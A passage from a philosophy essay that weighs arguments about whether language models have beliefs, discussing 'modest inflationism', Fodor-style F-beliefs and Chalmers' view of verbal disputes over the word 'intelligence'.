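Grzankowski and colleagues also criticise arguments that dismiss machine minds because of how the machines work or how engineers trained them, such as the argument that a model believes nothing because it only multiplies matrices. They reply that this works only if the explanation about matrices competes with the one about beliefs and is better. The two may not compete, since a full account of someone's neurons would not show that she had no beliefs, and the same point counted against Vannacci. The explanation about matrices is also uninformative, because it fits anything a model might do. Saying that a model can keep track of what other people believe, by contrast, lets us predict how it will do on other tests of that ability.

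They defend *modest inflationism*, without concluding that language models have minds like ours. This view allows us to credit models with states such as beliefs and desires when we can understand these in undemanding terms, but is more cautious about consciousness. On Fodor's undemanding account of belief, for example, believing something takes only an inner state that has that content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They call such a state an *F-belief*, and think it is a real mental state even if human belief involves more.

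Their criticism of the quick arguments is convincing, but F-beliefs require more than the authors suggest. An F-belief must have content, so someone who accepts the second premise can deny that a program by itself produces any. The authors also give some weight to the fact that so many people naturally say that language models have beliefs. This may be evidence of how people use the word "belief", but it is much weaker evidence about the models. If everyone agreed that a model had F-beliefs, Chalmers would see little point in arguing whether these were really beliefs.

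### One concept or several

Chalmers thinks most philosophical terms cover several useful concepts, which we should usually distinguish instead of fighting over the word. "Intelligence" seems to be an example. Someone trying to keep a hospital's computers safe needs to know what an AI system can do, while someone deciding whether the system can testify needs to know whether it means what it says. If they argue about whether it is intelligent, each may reject a correct answer to the other's question.

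There are also reasons to keep a single concept. In people, solving a wide range of problems and having thoughts about them go together, so the ordinary word lets us infer one from the other. If we split the concept, we may miss a real connection between performance and content. Perhaps a system can become good at enough different tasks only by having states that are about the things it deals with. That would be a reason to return to a single concept, but we would first have to find out whether it is true, which is easier with separate words for performance and content.

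Another reason is that words have consequences. Chalmers points out that it can matter a great deal whether people call something "torture", even if everyone agrees on what happened. If newspapers call a machine intelligent, readers may assume that it understands them and trust it too much. If they say it has no intelligence, readers may assume, as Searle did, that it poses no danger by itself. Settling on one meaning for the word wouldn't prevent both mistakes, because many people would go on hearing the other meaning. It would be safer to tell readers what the machine can do and, separately, whether there is good evidence that it understands.

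Sometimes a court has to decide what the word means, for example if a contract pays a company for building a "generally intelligent" machine. But the court would look at what the parties intended when they signed, and its decision would not settle whether the machine's states are about anything.

Calling the whole debate verbal would be premature. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that saying this about a philosophical debate carries "a heavy burden of proof", because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. Searle could settle his disagreement with Legg and Hutter about whether the Chinese Room is intelligent in this way, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still disagree with Cappelen and Dever about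 whether ChatGPT has any intentions.
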